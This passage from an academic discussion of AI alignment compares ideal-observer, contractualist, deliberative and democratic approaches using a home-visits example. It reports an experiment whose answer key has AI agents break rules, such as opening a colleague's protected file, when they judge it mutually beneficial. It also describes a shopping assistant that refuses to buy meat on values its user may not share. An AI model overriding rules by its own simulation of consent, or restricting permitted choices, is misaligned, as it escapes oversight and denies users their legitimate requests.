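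Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, objects to a different part of the observer ideal. She thinks much research on ethical AI treats a system as a kind of person and judges it by its answers to moral dilemmas, which implies that the perfect system would simulate a perfectly ethical human. In one study she discusses, the language model GPT-4 scored in the range of a graduate student on a psychological test of moral development. On this approach, moral mistakes seem to come from a lack of knowledge, which more data should fix.

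Dai mainly objects that the man could not hold such a simulator responsible for wrongly ending the visits, as he could a manager. She therefore wants us to see an AI system as the result of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims made choices, and to ask whether that process was legitimate. A defender of the ideal observer could reply that the theory was never about responsibility, because an imaginary judge can't take the blame for a real decision either. But once someone builds a machine to stand in for the observer and gives it power over people, those people will reasonably want to know who chose its values.

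### Simulating the negotiation

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should do what the people affected would agree to in a fair negotiation. Bringing those people together is usually too slow and expensive, so the system should approximate the result with fewer resources. It might apply a familiar rule or simulate the negotiation, and it should spend more effort when the case is unusual and the stakes are high. They accept that some cases call for real bargaining, especially new situations with many parties who need a definite agreement. The home visits fit that description fairly well.

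The proposed agreement is a contract that leaves each self-interested party better off than it would be without one, so it falls short of what Habermas meant by acceptance. But it at least requires everyone's consent, which maximizing Harsanyi's total utility does not.

Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the value of an agreement with a formula from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the parties' gains:

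Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ.

Each Δu is one person's gain in utility compared with having no agreement. If anybody gains nothing, the whole product is zero. Take as the starting point a service that offers neither visits nor treatment, and use the earlier figures, on which weekly visits are worth 2 to each of the 100 and treatment is worth 12 to each of the 20. Keeping all the visits gives the patients nothing and ending them all gives the 100 nothing, so both plans score zero and any compromise beats them. If the service keeps a fraction f of the visits and spends the rest of the money on treatment, with a lottery among the patients, the product is

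(2f)¹⁰⁰ × (12(1 − f))²⁰,

which is highest when f is 5/6.

Changing the 2 or the 12 doesn't affect this answer, because it multiplies the score of every compromise by the same amount. If the visits are worth 3, the service should still keep five-sixths of them. The formula therefore avoids the problem with adding up, where the verdict changed when the loss passed 2.4. It does assume that five visits out of six are worth five-sixths as much as all of them, which may be wrong for a man who has one guest a week. It also takes no account of how much more a patient needs treatment than the others need a visit, and leaves each patient with a one in six chance of being treated. The answer also depends on the starting point. If that is the present arrangement, in which the 100 already have their visits, they would refuse any cut because it would make them worse off.

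The system chooses between methods by subtracting the cost of using each one from the product it expects that method to achieve. This step is harder to defend, because measuring everyone's gains in units a tenth of the size would make the product for 120 people 10¹²⁰ times larger, and the cost would stop mattering. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their idea precise.

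They also ran an experiment with four language models current in 2025. The main set contained 240 stories about AI agents tempted to break a rule, for example by opening an unreachable research colleague's protected file. In half of the stories, which they called easy, breaking the rule would do more harm and bring a small benefit to one person. In the other half, the hard ones, it would do little harm and benefit everyone involved. In one prompt, they told the models to follow simple rules. In another, they told them to list the people affected and simulate how those people would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time, while ignoring prior ideas about rights or virtue. In a third, they told them to decide first whether the case was worth a simulation.

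The models that simulated a negotiation got nearly every answer right but wrote the most text. Those that followed rules wrote much less, and did well on the easy stories but badly on the hard ones. The third prompt was in between on both accuracy and length, and seemed to help the smallest model most.

An answer counted as "right" if it matched a key that Levine and colleagues had written. In the key, the agent should always break the rule in the hard stories and keep it in the easy ones, because those choices bring mutual benefit, which the bargaining prompt told the models to look for. The experiment therefore shows that the models can follow such an instruction and that doing so takes more computation. It doesn't establish whether they can predict what real people would accept, because nobody asked real people in the colleague's position. One of the tested models had also helped write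 the stories.

The prompt's assumption of perfect information is a particular problem for the home visits. The model has to imagine a man who knows exactly why he values the visit, but it also has to make up what he knows. If the model is given only the service's file, the man it imagines may argue fluently that his blood pressure is what matters. The experiments on couples and on relatives of patients give some reason for caution. Language models may have different weaknesses from people, but they also need a source for this information.

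Levine and colleagues mention fuller versions of the simulation. A system could model each person separately, with their own interests and values, or several AI systems could each argue for one party while a human committee accepted or rejected the result. Separate stand-ins would at least keep the 120 people distinct, and a patient's stand-in might raise an objection that the man's stand-in would have to answer. But if the same language model played every part, the stand-ins would probably share its gaps in knowledge, whereas the sister and the care worker each knew something different about the man with dementia. And the real man would have no chance to refuse unless he was on the committee.

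Another of their examples avoids this difficulty. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have agreed to a New Year's Eve party that will go on later. A system that knew about their agreement, and understood that the ban exists to protect them, could justify an exception. The neighbours have really consented and the system only has to find that out, whereas in the story about the protected file, the colleague's consent is part of what the system imagines.

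### Consulting real people

Other designers want machines to learn from deliberation between real people. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose that the most powerful AI systems should follow "the will of humanity". Borrowing from Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the considered preferences that finally determine what she does. They would record everyone's preferences about possible futures in a table with a row for each human being, which a system would use to decide how to act. A system that affects only some people would use only their rows, so the home visits would need 120 rows.

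Konya and colleagues admit that the table doesn't produce a decision by itself, and they leave open how to combine its rows. Nobody can give an opinion on every possible future, so someone would have to estimate most of the entries, and for those the proposal would again depend on hypothetical participation. They also chose to include people's separate judgments, not only those people reach together. The completed rows would therefore show what each of the 120 wanted after thinking it over, but not whether the man had given the patients a reason they could accept, as Habermas requires.

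In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the "Habermas Machine", a language model that drafts a statement on behalf of a group and lets the members criticise it. Leibo and colleagues cite this work together with Yudkowsky's as part of the search for an agreement that people's better selves would endorse. But Yudkowsky's machine would predict a person's considered view, while the Habermas Machine gives people a draft they can reject.

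This could suit people who know more than they can say. The machine might write that some of the 100 value having a guest, and the man could recognise himself in a sentence he would never have written. He could also correct it by saying that he doesn't care about guests in general, only about having something to offer. However, he might accept a sentence because it sounds better than anything he could write, as someone in psychoanalysis might accept a confident analyst's interpretation. If he dealt only with the machine, he would also miss some of what a meeting gives him. He found his best reason because a patient asked him why she should go without treatment. A draft could report her question, but the machine would choose the wording and perhaps soften it, so he could agree to the paragraph without ever feeling that he owed her an answer.

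People can also help to write the principles that guide a system. In constitutional AI, developers give a language model a written list of principles, have it use them to criticise and revise its own answers, and train it on the results. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that this is a way to make a model follow principles and doesn't determine who should choose them. A company could take the list from philosophers or ask the public. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers sounds more democratic, but it doesn't determine whose views should count either, and the result depends on whose ratings the company collects.

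Public principles are bound to be general. If the 120 contributed to the list, they might agree on "don't leave people who depend on you without company", which is close to the rule they reached in their imagined discussion. That would bring some of their experience into the system, but the principle doesn't reveal which of them has a daughter who never calls. This is why Habermas needed separate discourses of application. A system that consulted people only about its principles would have to apply those principles to particular cases without their help.

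### Whether the people affected should choose the values

Gabriel's case for consulting people would hold even if somebody discovered the true moral theory. That person, he argues, couldn't expect to convince everyone else of it by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. He concludes that the problem is "political not metaphysical", and that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all regard as fair.

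Gabriel considers three ways of finding principles for AI. People might already agree on some principles for different reasons, as they arguably do on human rights. Or we could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would then want AI to be safe and subject to some human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. Finally, people could discuss proposals and vote on them. Unlike a good argument alone, a vote means that people have actually endorsed the principle, and Gabriel thinks this endorsement may be necessary for systems that make decisions on a national or international scale.

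None of these proposals is easy. A review that Gabriel cites compared 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But these words meant different things in different documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were poorly represented. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present opinion, because past societies have accepted serious injustices. A defender of the ideal observer would agree and might add that a vote among slaveholders would have kept slavery. Participant theorists can answer that the enslaved would also have had a vote, though this doesn't help when everyone affected shares the mistake.

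Steingrüber and Baum examine the arguments for letting affected people decide and find gaps in all of them. The simplest argument is that people know best what is good for them, so they will be better off if they have a say. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes vote against their own interests, and that defenders of democracy need to compare it with decisions by good experts, not biased ones. In the home-visits case, the 100 know more about the visits than any expert, but many of them wouldn't say what they know.

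A related argument is that large groups tend to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If 101 people each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority has a chance of about 84 per cent. But if a shared blind spot reduces each person's chance to 45 per cent, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer for the voters to find. Steingrüber and Baum note that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about moral truth that leads many people to favour democratic methods.

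They find more promise in an argument about coercion. An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat restricts what its user can do, based on values she may not share. Normally we could defend a restriction by showing that it was morally correct, but when reasonable people disagree so deeply, nobody can show this. A democratic decision might justify the restriction instead, because the people subject to it had a say.

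However, the assistant coerces its user only if she can't easily do without it. If she can buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, it is no more coercive than a vegan shop. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that making sure people have alternatives could remove much of the problem, whoever chooses the values. This works for shopping, but the argument from coercion still mostly applies to the 100, who can't switch to another health service, and to the 20, who are waiting because they have nowhere else to go.

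Even so, a democratic procedure has difficulty supplying the justification. Its rules already contain moral assumptions, such as that everyone's vote should count equally, and somebody may reasonably reject them. Using a second procedure to justify those rules would require a third to justify the second. Habermas tried to meet this difficulty by deriving (U), but his derivation was incomplete. People who disagree deeply may also agree on very little. All 120 would probably accept "treat people with respect", but that principle doesn't settle whether a system should end the visits, and whoever makes it more specific may end up imposing their own values after all.

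Experts could try to justify their choices without a vote. One method weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and picks the option with the highest weighted score. Gabriel objects that its users still have to convince people who would assign different weights. The man with the tea, for example, could lose his visitor because a committee was 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism, when he might be less confident in it.

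Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public can do the task alone, and suggest dividing it. The task is to specify for an AI system which reasons are relevant to a case, how strong each one is, and how they combine into a verdict. The people affected might identify the reasons, for example, and experts might add any they had missed. This would be a sensible start for the home visits, because the 120 are the most likely to bring up the tea and the waiting, while a doctor may foresee a complication none of them has heard of. Someone would still have to judge how much the tea matters compared with the treatment. Steingrüber and Baum leave open, for future research, which parts of the task should go to experts and which to the people affected.
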